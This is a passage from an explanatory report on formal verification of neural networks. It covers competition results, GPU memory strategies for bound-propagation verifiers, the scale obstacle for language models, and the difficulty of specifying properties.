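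The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these queries, which would be a large advance if they are correct. However, ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so some of these proofs may be wrong. Another tool would be unlikely to expose a false proof, because the transformer queries exclude images for which a strong attack found a counterexample.

#### Memory and the size of deployed models

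Verifiers based on bound propagation usually have to fit the network and their own calculations into the memory of one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer with 262,144 nodes and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take up about 4 GB. They tried two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs.

In the first, each GPU stored and processed half of the weights and half of the bound calculations, which cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. But on deeper networks the method had to use interval arithmetic for some nodes, and the bounds became much looser, by more than 700 on one six-layer network.

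In the second method, each GPU stored half of the weights, and the GPUs assembled one full layer at a time. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for the larger of the two 100-class photograph classifiers. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes for each node took up most of the memory, and neither method divides them efficiently.

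The largest language models with published sizes have about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers. At four bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill more than 80 of the 48 GB GPUs used in these experiments. Larger networks usually also need more splits.

Verifying the program that runs a network is harder still. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on neural network code. The verifiers did best on individual components, such as single layers and activation functions. On whole networks, they solved fewer than 10% of the problems, and many stopped giving useful answers.

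#### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier also needs a precisely stated property to check. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out in 2017 that nobody can list all the natural inputs around which a classifier should be stable, and they called the regions that researchers use somewhat arbitrary. A small box around an image is convenient because people agree that everything in it deserves the same label, but the full region that deserves that label is probably larger and less regular in shape. Most image benchmarks in the 2026 competition still use such boxes.

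The range of properties has nevertheless grown. In some benchmarks, the property is that a controller keeps a simulated system stable, or that a safety condition holds for every possible state of the system. Unlike the first version, VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network.

A separate competition covers properties of a whole system over time, where the network controls a moving object and its output affects its next input. The 2026 report by Sasaki and others describes it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which covers only the network itself.

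Language models are hard to verify partly because they have so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run the model and read its answers. To prove a property for all texts up to a certain length, this verifier would in the worst case have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Verifiers that analyse the weights don't have to try every text, but they still need a compact description of the permitted inputs. The paper therefore recommends restricting proofs to structured sets of texts, such as those that follow a formal grammar.

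The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid most of these difficulties. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The classifier, which has only 128 ReLUs, takes a 30-number version of that list as input. The benchmark's designers defined each query by rewording a sentence in many ways and drawing the smallest box around the resulting points.

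Two tools answered all 1,080 of these queries. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.
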